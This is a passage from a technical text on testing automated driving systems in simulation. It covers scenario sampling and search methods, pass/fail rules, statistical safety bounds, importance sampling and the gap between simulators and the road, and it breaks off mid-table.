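*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) compares stored-image and closed-loop testing on three public networks that steer a car from camera images. The researchers generated 90 simulated scenarios. In the stored-image test, each network predicted steering angles for images of a drive it did not control, and passed if its average error was below 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car, and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

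| Network | Failed in the loop | Of these, passed on stored images |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 of 90 | 40 |
| Chauffeur | 72 of 90 | 57 |
| Komanda | 76 of 90 | 53 |

Two-thirds of the failures in closed-loop tests had looked acceptable on stored images. Only two cases failed on stored images but passed in the closed loop, both because the road was too short for the car to drift further.

Small errors add up when the network steers the car. A car heading 1 degree off course at 30 km/h moves about 15 centimetres sideways every second, so after seven seconds it is a metre off. In a stored recording, the next image always shows the road from the correct position, so the error starts again from zero. In one of the 90 scenarios, the network's error never reached 1 degree on any image, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane.

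The failure rates are weak evidence about production cars, because the three networks had learned to steer from a single dashboard video and the scenarios included rain, snow and fog. The comparison between the two methods is still fair, since both used the same networks and scenarios. The researchers also looked for conditions, such as a particular type of road, in which stored images would be enough. No rule they found predicted with more than 71 percent accuracy whether the two methods would agree.

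Although a pedestrian braking system doesn't steer, its braking makes every later image differ from the recording, so a recording can't show whether the car would have stopped in time. Borg and colleagues cite this research as a reason to test SMIRK while it controls a car's brakes, as well as testing its detector on images.

### From a sentence to a test case

Engineers usually describe a scenario at three levels of detail. The scheme goes back to PEGASUS, a German research project on automated highway driving, and *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) defines the levels. The table shows one pedestrian crossing described at each level.

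| Level | Description | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A pedestrian crosses a straight road in front of the car. | early planning |
| Logical | The car drives at 30–70 km/h. The pedestrian walks at 1–2 m/s and sets off when the car is 20–60 m away. | technical requirements |
| Concrete | The car drives at 50 km/h. The pedestrian walks at 1.5 m/s and sets off when the car is 40 m away. | one simulator run |

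Some researchers now add a fourth level. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) lists an "abstract" level between the functional and the logical one.

When engineers turn a written description into numerical ranges, they can leave out cases that the description covers. The sentence in the table includes a child who runs across the road, but a speed range of 1–2 m/s excludes that child. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, describes the same problem for the ODD and calls a mismatch between the ODD's wording and its parameter ranges a major source of gaps in specifications.

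Even a concrete scenario leaves open how the car under test will behave, as *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) points out, so it doesn't determine the outcome. The scenario becomes a test case when the engineers add a verdict rule, for example that the car must never come within 1 metre of the pedestrian while moving.

### Grids, pairs and random values

A logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones, so engineers have to choose which to run. The simplest method is a grid, in which they take evenly spaced values for each parameter and run every combination. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) used a grid in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* to test a planner that follows or overtakes a slower car on a two-lane highway. They took eleven values for each of the two speeds and the initial gap, which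 gave 1,331 runs. The car left the road in 56 runs and the planner found no valid path in 52, for a total of 108 failures.

The number of runs in a grid grows quickly as parameters are added. When the researchers added the car's position in the lane, wind and road friction, they needed 19,800 runs, even with fewer values for some parameters. Using eleven values for all six parameters would have required about 1.8 million runs, which would take one computer about 20 months at 30 seconds per run.

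One way to reduce the number of simulation runs is to divide each parameter's range into equivalence classes, within which the system should behave alike, and test one value from each class. With a neural network, testers can only guess at these classes, because a detector may find a pedestrian at 40 metres and miss the same person at 41.

Pairwise testing then reduces the number of combinations. Every value of one parameter has to occur at least once with every value of each other parameter, but not every set of three values has to occur. Three parameters with three values each give 27 combinations, but nine tests cover all the pairs. The last column of the table shows whether the front of the car would hit the pedestrian if the car didn't brake, assuming the pedestrian starts 3 metres to the side of the car's 2-metre-wide path.

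| Test | Car speed (km/h) | Walking speed (m/s) | Car's distance at the start (m) | Hit without braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 | 20 | no |
| 2 | 30 | 1.5 | 40 | no |
| 3 | 30 | 2 | 60 | no |
| 4 | 50 | 1 | 40 | no |
| 5 | 50 | 1.5 | 60 | no |
| 6 | 50 | 2 | 20 | no |
| 7 | 70 | 1 | 60 | yes |
| 8 | 70 | 1.5 | 20 | no |
| 9 | 70 | 2 | 40 | yes |

The reduction in test cases is much larger with more parameters. In the steering study, 90 scenarios covered all pairs of values for 32 attributes, which have more than four billion combinations.

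Pairwise testing works well for finding faults that depend on one or two parameters, such as a detector that fails on snow at night. It is less suited to timing, because whether a car and a pedestrian meet depends on all three values in the table. If the car didn't brake, nine of the 27 combinations would lead to a collision, and the pairwise tests include only two of them. Engineers can avoid this problem by choosing the point on the bumper where the pedestrian would be hit and using it to calculate the starting distance, so that every test requires the car to brake.

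Random sampling avoids the fixed steps of a grid. Engineers often use a version called Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into as many slices as there are tests and uses every slice once, so the values don't bunch together. Random sampling is slow to find rare failures. If one combination in a thousand fails, a thousand random runs have a 37 percent chance of missing every failure. If engineers draw values as often as they occur in real traffic, they can also use the results to estimate the failure rate on the road.

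### Searching for failures

A search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. Because most runs pass, it needs more information than a pass or fail verdict. Suppose a car stops 6 metres, 3 metres and 1 metre from a pedestrian in three runs. All three pass, but the third is much closer to a failure, so parameter values near those of the third run are worth trying. A fitness function expresses this closeness as a number, such as the minimum distance or the lowest time to collision (TTC) during the run. TTC also takes speed into account, so it distinguishes a car that approaches a pedestrian slowly from one that approaches at 70 km/h.

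In *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (2016), Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues searched for failures in PeVi, a camera system that warns drivers about pedestrians. They varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position. They used three fitness functions: the minimum distance between car and pedestrian, the pedestrian's minimum distance from the zone where PeVi must give its most urgent warning, and the lowest time to collision.

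The search compares test cases on each of the three measures separately instead of adding the numbers together. It keeps a test case unless another one dominates it. One test case dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. For example, take three test cases and two measures on which lower values are more dangerous, and so better for the search: A with 1 metre and 1.2 seconds, B with 2 metres and 1.5 seconds, and C with 3 metres and 0.8 seconds. A dominates B because it is more dangerous on both measures. Neither A nor C dominates the other, so the search keeps both, and the engineers get different kinds of dangerous situation.

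The algorithm, NSGA-II, imitates breeding. It simulates ten random test cases and keeps the best. It then creates new test cases by mixing the parameter values of pairs of those it kept and shifting some values at random, and simulates these too.

Each simulation took about two minutes, so the researchers trained small neural networks, called surrogate models, to predict the fitness values without running the simulator. The search skipped a simulation only if the test case was unlikely to be among the best even at the favourable end of the prediction's margin of error. This reduced the average number of simulations per generation from 10 to 7.9.

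Across 40 repetitions of 150 minutes each, the search with the surrogate found significantly better test cases than random sampling. Its advantage over the same search without the surrogate was not statistically significant. Training the surrogate required 1,000 simulations, or about 33 hours, so it is worthwhile only if engineers reuse it many times.

The search found situations in which PeVi missed a pedestrian or reacted very late, and an expert at the company confirmed that manual testing had not covered them. But PeVi only warns, and the simulated car kept a constant speed, so the fitness functions measured how dangerous a situation was rather than how badly PeVi handled it. In a car that brakes by itself, a missed detection shortens the minimum distance, which helps the search find the system's own errors.

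Sorokin and colleagues ran such a search on a pedestrian crossing, using the same three parameters as the table of nine tests. They compared a simple simulator, which supplies the pedestrian's exact position, with a detailed one, which simulates lidar and more realistic vehicle motion. SimFusion uses both: it predicts from the parameters whether the two simulators would give the same verdict, and runs the detailed one when it predicts different verdicts. The table gives averages over six searches of three hours each. All the failures occurred in the detailed simulator, either during the search or when the researchers checked them afterwards.

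| Search method | Runs | Failures | Share of failure types found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 663 | 17 | 23% |
| Detailed simulator | 360 | 76 | 60% |
| Detailed simulator with surrogate | 310 | 164 | 11% |
| SimFusion | 410 | 247 | 94% |

The number of failures a search finds can be misleading. The surrogate search found more than twice as many as the search that used only the detailed simulator, but most were variations on the same few. A new type of failure is more useful to the engineers who have to fix the software than many repeats of a known one. SimFusion found the most failures and the most types, but it also missed some. When the researchers took a sample of the cases that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20 percent failed.

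### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation suits simulators that are too slow for hundreds of runs. After each run, it updates a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the fitness of every untested combination and how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function then picks the next run. One option is the probability of improvement:

PI(x) = Φ((μ(x) − y⁺ − ξ) / σ(x))

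Here μ(x) is the predicted fitness at x, σ(x) is its standard deviation, y⁺ is the highest fitness so far, ξ is an optional margin and Φ converts the result into a probability. Awasthi and colleagues used the car's largest sideways displacement as the fitness and counted anything above 3.5 metres as leaving the road. If the largest displacement so far is 3 metres and ξ is 0, a combination with a prediction of 2.8 ± 0.2 metres has a 16 percent chance of exceeding that. One with a prediction of 2 ± 2 metres has a 31 percent chance, so the search tries the less certain one first.

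The method typically found the first failure of each kind in fewer than 100 runs, compared with the grid's 1,331. But it could get stuck when it used the probability of improvement with sideways displacement, and it missed one of the two kinds in five of ten searches. Thompson sampling, an alternative that draws one plausible fitness curve at random and tests its highest point, found both kinds every time.

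The comparison with the grid overstates the method's advantage, because the grid maps every failure while the search stops at the first of each kind. Of the 1,331 combinations, 52 produced one kind of failure and 56 the other, so random picking would find both kinds in fewer than 40 runs on average. In the version with six parameters, failures were so common that random picking would need about 28 runs, fewer than the 30 the search starts with. Awasthi and colleagues show that the method can find failures, but they do not show that it beats random sampling, which Ben Abdessalem and colleagues did show for their own method. A fair test would use a system that fails much less often.

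### Scenarios from recorded traffic

Engineers can also take scenarios from real traffic, so each one reflects something drivers have actually done. *The ConScenD Dataset* contains concrete scenarios from highD, a set of highway recordings, for testing automated lane-keeping systems under UN Regulation No. 157.

A near miss in a recording can disappear on replay, because the car under test won't drive like the one it replaces. Bi and colleagues took a scene from highD in which a car cut in 7 metres ahead of another. When Apollo drove the second car, the gap at the same point was about 36 metres. The larger gap is somewhat to Apollo's credit, but the run doesn't show how it handles a gap of 7 metres. Engineers can preserve the danger by making the other car cut in when it reaches a set distance from the car under test, as Sorokin and colleagues did, instead of at a set time.

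Recordings also contain few accidents, so researchers turn to crash reports. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) uses GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, to read the text and sketches in US crash reports. The model fills in a fixed form covering the weather, the road, the vehicles and the traffic rule that someone broke. A template then turns the form into a program for the simulator and varies details the report leaves open, such as exact speeds.

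The model's forms matched those filled in by people on all the weather and road details, 98 percent of the vehicles' movements and 97 percent of the rule violations. The researchers ran 2,000 variations in CARLA, an open-source simulator, and these consistently reproduced the intended violations. The form describes the road only by its general shape, and the template picks a ready-made map to match, so the simulated junction may look quite different from the real one. The form's published vocabulary lists cars and trucks but no pedestrians.

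### Scenarios written by language models

Language models can also write the simulator program directly from a description. In *Chat2Scenic*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 123 scenarios from UN regulations, the US road safety agency NHTSA and a public driving benchmark. Their method writes the program in parts: the road, the car under test, each other road user and finally the conditions for starting and stopping. At every step, the model receives the code written so far, similar examples and the relevant documentation.

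About 76 percent of Chat2Scenic's programs compiled, meaning the scenario software accepted them as valid code. The figure was 30 percent for an older method that assembles stored pieces of code and 16 percent for one that writes the whole program in one go. On a broader accuracy score, Chat2Scenic reached 58 percent and the older methods about 11 percent each. An engineer still has to check whether the programs that compile match the regulation, because valid code can describe the wrong scenario, such as a pedestrian walking away from the road.

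Ordinary code can catch many of these mistakes before a run. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model proposes variations on a known failure and fixed rules check them. The rules reject any vehicle whose starting position is off the road or overlaps the car under test, and any route that no longer passes where the original failure occurred. After the run, the tool discards results from unreliable simulations.

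Generated scenarios also need a check that their motion is physically possible. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that they can look realistic and still be unsuitable for industrial testing, for instance because no vehicle could follow the path. A car taking a bend with a radius of 20 metres at 20 metres per second would need a sideways acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can provide. If the car under test crashes into a car moving this way, the scenario is at fault.

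### Deciding pass or fail

The rules for passing or failing a test have to match the system's job. For the pedestrian crossing, Sorokin and colleagues recorded a failure if the car came within 1 metre of the pedestrian while moving. If the rule had also covered stationary cars, a pedestrian could have caused a failure by walking up to one. When another car cut in, a time to collision below 0.5 seconds counted as a failure. In a third scenario, the car also failed if it ended up more than 2 metres from its goal, so it couldn't pass the test by standing still.

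A brake assistant could similarly pass its tests without working properly. If every test contains a pedestrian on a collision course, a car that always brakes passes them all. The test set therefore also needs situations in which the car should drive on, such as when a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb, and hard braking counts as a failure.

Some collisions are unavoidable. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 8 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car will hit them at about 29 km/h even if it brakes immediately at 8 m/s², because it needs 12 metres to stop. Counting this as a failure would make a good braking system look defective. It would also ruin a search for test cases, because the surest way to get a minimum distance of zero is to put a pedestrian directly in front of the bumper. Developers could fix the "failure" only by making the car brake for parked vans,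 which is ghost braking. A better test here is whether the car braked as early and as hard as it could.

Many generated collisions may be of this kind. In *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), language models write scenarios intended to cause collisions. The researchers call a collision avoidable if, at some moment shortly before it, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or more space ahead than

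d = v² / 2a + 1.5

with v as its speed and a as braking of 6.5 m/s². At 15 metres per second, d is about 19 metres. By this rule, about 40 percent of the collisions were avoidable when CARLA's built-in autopilot drove, and 84 percent when a learned driving system did. For an older generator called ChatScene, the figure was 24 percent, so three-quarters of its collisions revealed no clear mistake by the autopilot. Even these figures may be too high. The formula allows no time to react, and half a second at that speed adds 7.5 metres. A car with free space beside it may also have no time to use it.

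Other rules depend on what the car could perceive. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) treats a collision as avoidable only if the car's sensors detected the other road user early enough. That is reasonable when someone is hidden behind a van, but it also means a collision counts as unavoidable if the sensors miss a person in plain view. Engineers can fix this by calculating when a working sensor would have had a clear line of sight.

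UN Regulation No. 157 counts a collision as preventable if a simulated skilled and attentive driver would have avoided it. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) turns this into a probability, because even attentive drivers react differently. If the simulated driver crashes in 100 of 1,000 repetitions, the scenario has a collision probability of 0.1, and the engineers choose the probability above which a collision counts as unpreventable. This human benchmark is lenient towards a machine that can react faster than a person, because it counts some collisions that the machine could have avoided as unpreventable.

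The result also depends on when the test begins. Once the pedestrian appears from behind the van, a car at 50 km/h can't avoid the collision. If it had slowed to 30 km/h before passing the van, it would have needed less than 5 metres to stop. With a driver assistance system, the driver chooses the speed, so the test should begin when the pedestrian becomes visible. An automated driving system chooses its own speed, so its test should begin early enough to include that choice.

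### Scenarios nobody thought of

Engineers can check what their tests have left out by dividing scenarios into classes and counting how many classes the tests include. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) reports such a count for 113,767 short segments of simulated test drives. The segments covered more than 90 percent of the classes when the classification was limited to features that matter for pedestrians, but only 26 percent of the classes in the full classification, leaving 3,702 unseen. In one of the simpler classifications, 15 of the 175 classes that occurred accounted for three-quarters of the segments, so driving further on the same roads would mostly repeat common situations.

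A coverage figure is meaningless without the list of classes. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) gives an extreme example in which the only classes are "driving on motorway" and driving elsewhere, so one recording of each gives full coverage. The paper also distinguishes coverage from completeness, which depends on whether the scenarios describe every relevant detail of the driving data.

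*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) argues that coverage based on descriptive tags cannot show which classes of scenario are missing, because experts choose the tags in advance. It also describes a statistical approach by Hauer and colleagues, who treat recorded traffic as draws from an urn. If a class makes up a share p of all traffic scenarios, the chance of not seeing it in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a class that occurs once in 10,000 scenarios, about 30,000 draws reduce that chance to 5 percent.

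This lets engineers estimate how common an unseen class could still be without naming it. But the draws have to be independent and come from the traffic the car will meet, and someone has to notice when a scenario is new. If the software labels a person with an umbrella as "pedestrian", the new case goes unnoticed, however many recordings there are. Searches have the same limitation, since they vary only the parameters engineers give them.

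ISO 21448 therefore requires developers to look for unknown hazardous scenarios as well as test the known ones. As Borg and colleagues describe the process, developers add each scenario they find to the known ones, then estimate how likely the car is to meet those still unknown. Once a road test reveals a problem with umbrellas, engineers can add the umbrella's size, colour and angle as parameters and simulate thousands of variations.

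## What a passed simulation shows about the road

A car can pass thousands of simulated tests and still fail on the road. The tests may have been too few to reveal a rare failure, or the simulator may differ from the road in a way that hides a failure. More tests help catch rare failures but don't make the simulator more accurate.

### How much a run of passes proves

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and the results are independent. Its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with n passes:

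(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, an engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is at most about 0.3 percent. A system worse than that would pass all 1,000 tests less than one time in 20.

The same formula works for distances. If A is the highest acceptable number of harmful events per mile, the car has to drive about 3/A miles without one. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, applied this reasoning to road deaths. American traffic had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The estimate became a standard argument for simulation. *The Reality Gap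 in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) still gives the requirement as hundreds of millions of kilometres.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that a team can't simply keep driving after a harmful event, because every extension gives an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck. A team that decides in advance to allow one event needs about 4.7/A miles instead of 3/A. Even a system with a tenth of the acceptable rate of harmful events has a 26 percent chance of at least one within 3/A miles, and so of failing the test. The example in ISO 21448 uses a confidence level of only 67 percent, which reduces the distance from 3/A to 1.1/A miles.

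### Why hand-picked tests do not support the bound

The 3/n bound holds only if the test cases are independent random draws from the traffic the car will meet. Engineers usually choose test cases for other reasons, such as covering a range of speeds or finding failures. SMIRK's 4,928 scenarios form a grid, which gives rare and common situations the same weight. Passing all of them would therefore not show that the system fails on the road less than 0.06 percent of the time. Neighbouring points on a grid are also very similar. If 1,000 tests consist of 50 situations in 20 nearly identical versions each, they provide little more evidence than 50 tests, and the bound is closer to 6 percent than to 0.3 percent.

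If a search for failures ends with 60 percent of its test cases failing, that does not mean the car would fail in 60 percent of real encounters. *TeraSim* (2025) similarly argues that crashes per mile in predefined scenarios are not a reliable estimate of the crash rate on the road, because those scenarios don't follow the frequencies of natural driving.

Engineers can relate simulation results to real traffic by weighting each scenario. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method by de Gelder and colleagues in which engineers list the scenarios in the ODD, estimate how often each occurs per hour of driving, and multiply that by the system's failure rate in simulation. If a pedestrian steps out in front of the car once in 50 hours, and the system fails in one such case in 1,000, this scenario adds one failure per 50,000 hours. The expected failure rate is the sum over all listed scenarios,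 so it leaves out any scenario missing from the list, however dangerous.

### Importance sampling

Test cases drawn at random from ordinary traffic avoid these problems, but nearly all of them are uneventful. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash in a single time step between one in a billion and one in a million. At the lower figure and ten steps per second, a simulator would have to cover about 317 years of driving to produce 100 crashes, and the estimated crash probability would still have a statistical error of about 10 percent.

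Importance sampling makes dangerous situations common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of situation x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimated crash probability is

P ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ W(xᵢ) C(xᵢ), with W(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where C(xᵢ) is the probability of a crash in situation xᵢ, or simply 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. In the following example, a pedestrian steps out on one trip in 1,000, and the car hits 2 percent of the people who do. The engineers make a pedestrian step out in half of their 1,000 runs.

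| | Pedestrian steps out | Nobody steps out |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in traffic | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Probability in the test | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight W | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Expected runs | 500 | 500 |
| Expected crashes | 10 | 0 |

The estimate is 10 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.00002, or one crash in 50,000 trips, which is correct. Ordinary random sampling would need about 500,000 runs to be equally precise.

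The estimate can be badly wrong if some kinds of failure remain rare under q. Suppose the car also crashes on one in 100,000 trips on which nobody steps out, for example because it fails to detect a person already lying in the road. The true crash probability is then about 0.00003. But 500 runs in which nobody steps out have only a 0.5 percent chance of including such a crash, so nearly every set of 1,000 runs still gives an estimate of about 0.00002. When a set does include one, that crash adds 0.002 to the estimate, a hundred times its usual value. These errors average out over many repetitions, so statisticians call the method unbiased, but a carmaker normally has only one set of results.

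*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a test environment that sets q automatically. It starts from a model of ordinary traffic that produces realistic crash rates and types of crash. It then finds the surrounding vehicle that matters most and scores each manoeuvre that vehicle could make, multiplying how often drivers make it by how likely it is to cause a crash. If hard braking has a probability of 0.001 and causes a crash one time in ten, it scores 0.0001. A cut-in that is ten times as common but causes a crash only one time in 500 scores 0.00002, so the environment concentrates on hard braking.

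The developers don't yet know how the car under test will behave, so they have to use a stand-in to estimate the likelihood of a crash. Both this work and its successor, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), use a model of human driving. This works well for situations that are hard for any driver, but less well for weaknesses that people don't share, such as missing a person in plain view, because nothing in the method makes those situations more common. The correction is also based only on the simulated traffic, so if real drivers brake hard twice as often as the simulated ones, the weights and the crash estimate are wrong.

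### Estimating the residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures. Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways of estimating it with less driving, using the example of ghost braking, in which an emergency braking system brakes without cause. They start from a limit taken from ISO 21448, which allows ghost braking no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. This limit is strict because most ghost braking does not end in a collision.

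Testers can relax the requirement by working out how often ghost braking leads to harm. Suppose the acceptable rate is one rear-end collision per million kilometres. If another car is following closely in one case in five, and its driver fails to react in time in a quarter of those, one ghost braking in 20 ends in a collision. The system may then brake needlessly once per 50,000 kilometres, and the test distance falls from 3 million kilometres to 150,000. This reduction depends entirely on the two fractions, and underestimating either one makes the test too easy.

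A similar split combines road data with simulation. To estimate how often a car misses pedestrians, developers can measure on the road how often people step into its path, and in a simulator how often the system then fails to brake. Multiplying the two gives the rate of misses. If each estimate has 95 percent confidence, the product has at least 90 percent. The simulator only has to provide the failure rate in a given situation, which is much easier than reproducing how often every situation occurs in traffic.

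Extreme value analysis estimates collision rates from near misses. Developers record a measure of danger, such as the lowest time to collision (TTC) in each encounter, fit a statistical curve to the most dangerous values, and extend it to the point where a collision occurs. According to the review, Åsljung and colleagues used far less driving than the 3/A rule requires and obtained collision rates that agreed with traffic statistics, but the result varied considerably with the choice of measure. The extrapolation also assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses, as they are for a car that usually brakes late. But a car that brakes perfectly for everyone it detects, and not at all for the few people it fails to detect, may have no near misses to extrapolate from.

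Carmakers also replay recorded sensor data through new software, which saves them from repeating every drive after an update. This stops working when the hardware changes, because a camera with a different resolution or mounting position would have recorded different images. Betschinske and colleagues concluded that none of the ten approaches can fully replace driving on the road.

### Where a simulator differs from the road

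The reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in a simulator and how it behaves on the road. It can cause tests to miss real failures when the simulator is too easy, or to produce failures that would never occur on the road when the simulator is unrealistic in other ways.

Camera images are the most obvious source of mismatch between simulation and the road. Simulated cars, people and road markings differ from real ones in shape, texture and light, and a network may react to differences that a person would hardly notice. Errors in simulated radar are harder to see. A radar simulator needs a figure for how strongly a pedestrian reflects the signal, which in reality changes with posture, clothing and angle. Lidar is also difficult to simulate because of effects such as spray from wet roads and laser pulses that don't return.

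Accurate vehicle dynamics matter most when a result is close. Suppose a simulated car reaches full braking instantly, but the real one needs 0.4 seconds to build it up. At 15 metres per second, the real car travels about 3 metres further before stopping. If the simulated car stops 10 metres from a pedestrian, the real car still stops in time, but if the simulated car stops only 2 metres away, the real car hits the pedestrian.

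Simulated road users can behave differently from real ones, and better graphics can't fix that. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) lists three faults in simulated dangerous traffic: people behave unnaturally, vehicles move unnaturally, and the mix of situations differs from real crashes. Real crashes usually develop over several seconds as people respond to each other. A simulated driver who simply swerves into the car gives it none of the early signs that a real one might. The paper's method searches records of real crashes for similar situations and uses them to guide the simulated road users.

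Timing errors are easy to overlook because nothing looks wrong on the screen. If a simulator sends sensor data every 40 milliseconds and one message goes missing, a car moving at 15 metres per second travels for 80 milliseconds, or 1.2 metres, without new data. Some simulators also give different results when engineers repeat the same test, which makes the difference between simulation and road harder to measure because part of it may be chance.

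### How researchers measure the gap

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measure or reduce the reality gap, chosen from 4,195 publications. Of these, 84 focused solely on perception and 51 solely on the driving scenario. Only 21 concentrated on steering, braking and vehicle motion, and 15 on the behaviour of other road users. None focused mainly on how the car estimates its own position. Among the studies of perception, 56 dealt with cameras alone and 10 with radar alone.

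A study can compare sensor data, the car's path, its acceleration or braking, or safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 of the 235 studies used measures from more than one of these groups, and three used all four. This is a serious weakness, because a better score in one group may not improve the others. For example, sharper simulated images may not change how the car drives, and a small delay may cause a collision in a test the car would otherwise pass.

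The most direct method is to run the same scenarios in the simulator and with a real car, then compare the pass or fail results. Suppose engineers do this 200 times.

| | Passes on the road | Fails on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in the simulator | 180 | 8 |
| Fails in the simulator | 4 | 8 |

The simulation and road verdicts agree in 188 of 200 cases, or 94 percent, but 8 of the 16 cases that failed on the road had passed in simulation. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend publishing the full table and separating routine scenarios from those close to the pass mark.

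Some studies have compared simulated tests with physical ones, but many use small vehicles. Stocco and colleagues, for example, compared a small-scale car with its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its track. Fremont and colleagues worked out scenarios in a simulator and repeated them with a full-size car. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude from such work that failures found in simulation may only partly carry over to the physical vehicle. A small car has real sensors and motors, so testing it reveals faults that don't appear in a simulator, but its weight, tyres and camera height differ from those of a family car.

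### The same tests in two simulators

Comparing two simulators is cheaper than building a physical test, and it shows how much a test result depends on the simulator. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested PeVi, the pedestrian warning system from the earlier search experiment, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They kept the scene as simple as possible, with one car and one pedestrian on a straight road and no buildings or shadows.

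The researchers ran the same search 40 times in each simulator, for 150 minutes each time, and found 400 dangerous scenarios per simulator, all ending in a collision or a near miss. PeVi missed the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC ones, so the two simulators seemed to agree closely. They then ran each set of scenarios in the other simulator.

| Original result | Scenarios | Pedestrian missed in the other simulator | Pedestrian detected, still dangerous | No longer dangerous |
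|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in PreScan | 229 | 78 | 45 | 106 |
| Detected in PreScan | 171 | 38 | 114 | 19 |
| Missed in Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 | 0 | 24 |
| Detected in Pro-SiVIC | 164 | 0 | 64 | 100 |

About 90 percent of the failures found in Pro-SiVIC also occurred in PreScan, but only 34 percent of those found in PreScan occurred in Pro-SiVIC. In nearly half of the PreScan failures, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other when the test was rerun in Pro-SiVIC, although the speeds and starting positions were the same. This suggests that the mismatch comes from differences in how the simulators move cars and people rather than from PeVi.

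The apparent cause of the failures also differed between the two simulators. In PreScan, most failures occurred when the car drove faster than 68 km/h, whereas in Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's direction and speed explained most failures. The only clear pattern in both was that PeVi missed the pedestrian in every scenario where the car drove at 72 km/h or more.

Some differences came from the setup. The pedestrian in PreScan was a man who swung his arms, and the one in Pro-SiVIC was a woman who ran like a sprinter. PeVi also lost about a fifth of the messages from Pro-SiVIC, so the researchers repeated each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result. Setup differences like these would be just as hard to eliminate in a commercial project, so they are part of the finding.

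The measures used in the search were not equally reliable. The pedestrian's distance from PeVi's warning zone differed between simulators by at most 1 metre in nearly 90 percent of the scenarios, but the lowest TTC differed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49 percent of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios and 30 percent of the PreScan ones. Borg and colleagues therefore recommend using several simulators and choosing measures that depend less on a simulator's internal workings. They ran no physical tests, so they could not tell which simulator was closer to real road conditions.

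### Combining simulators

When two simulators give different results, engineers can treat the failures that occur in both as the most credible. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tested this on a lane-keeping network. It combined the results of two general-purpose simulators, giving priority to failures that both predicted, and compared them with results from a digital twin of a small physical car. The combination predicted failures on the twin better than either simulator alone. However, the twin is also a simulation, and two simulators with the same unrealistic tyre model will produce the same errors.

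SimFusion, by Sorokin and colleagues, combines a simple and a detailed simulator mainly to save time. The researchers ran 592 scenarios in both simulators to train a classifier that predicts when the two will agree. During a search, SimFusion uses the simple simulator only if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8.

The two simulators gave the same result in 78.5 percent of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and 62.3 percent for another, FrenetiX. Nearly all of these matching results were passes. Only 1.7 percent of scenarios failed in both simulators, and for each driving system the simple simulator reproduced at most about a quarter of the detailed one's failures. In the scenario where a car cuts in, the simple simulator ran about 612 tests per search and found no failure that the detailed one confirmed. The detailed simulator found about 129 failures in 320 tests,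 and SimFusion found 177 in 305.

SimFusion needed 31 percent fewer runs of the detailed simulator than a search that used only that simulator. It also found 17 to 22 percent more failures than a version that chose between the simulators at random, so the classifier's predictions contributed to the result. In a sample of FrenetiX cases that had passed in the simple simulator, 16 percent failed in the detailed one. A team could use SimFusion to find faults, but couldn't count passes in the simple simulator as evidence of safety. The study's only reference was the detailed simulator, so its results don't show how many of the failures would occur with a real car.

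### Putting real parts into the test

Engineers can narrow the gap by replacing simulated parts with real ones. The usual names describe how far they have gone.

| Setup | Real | Simulated |
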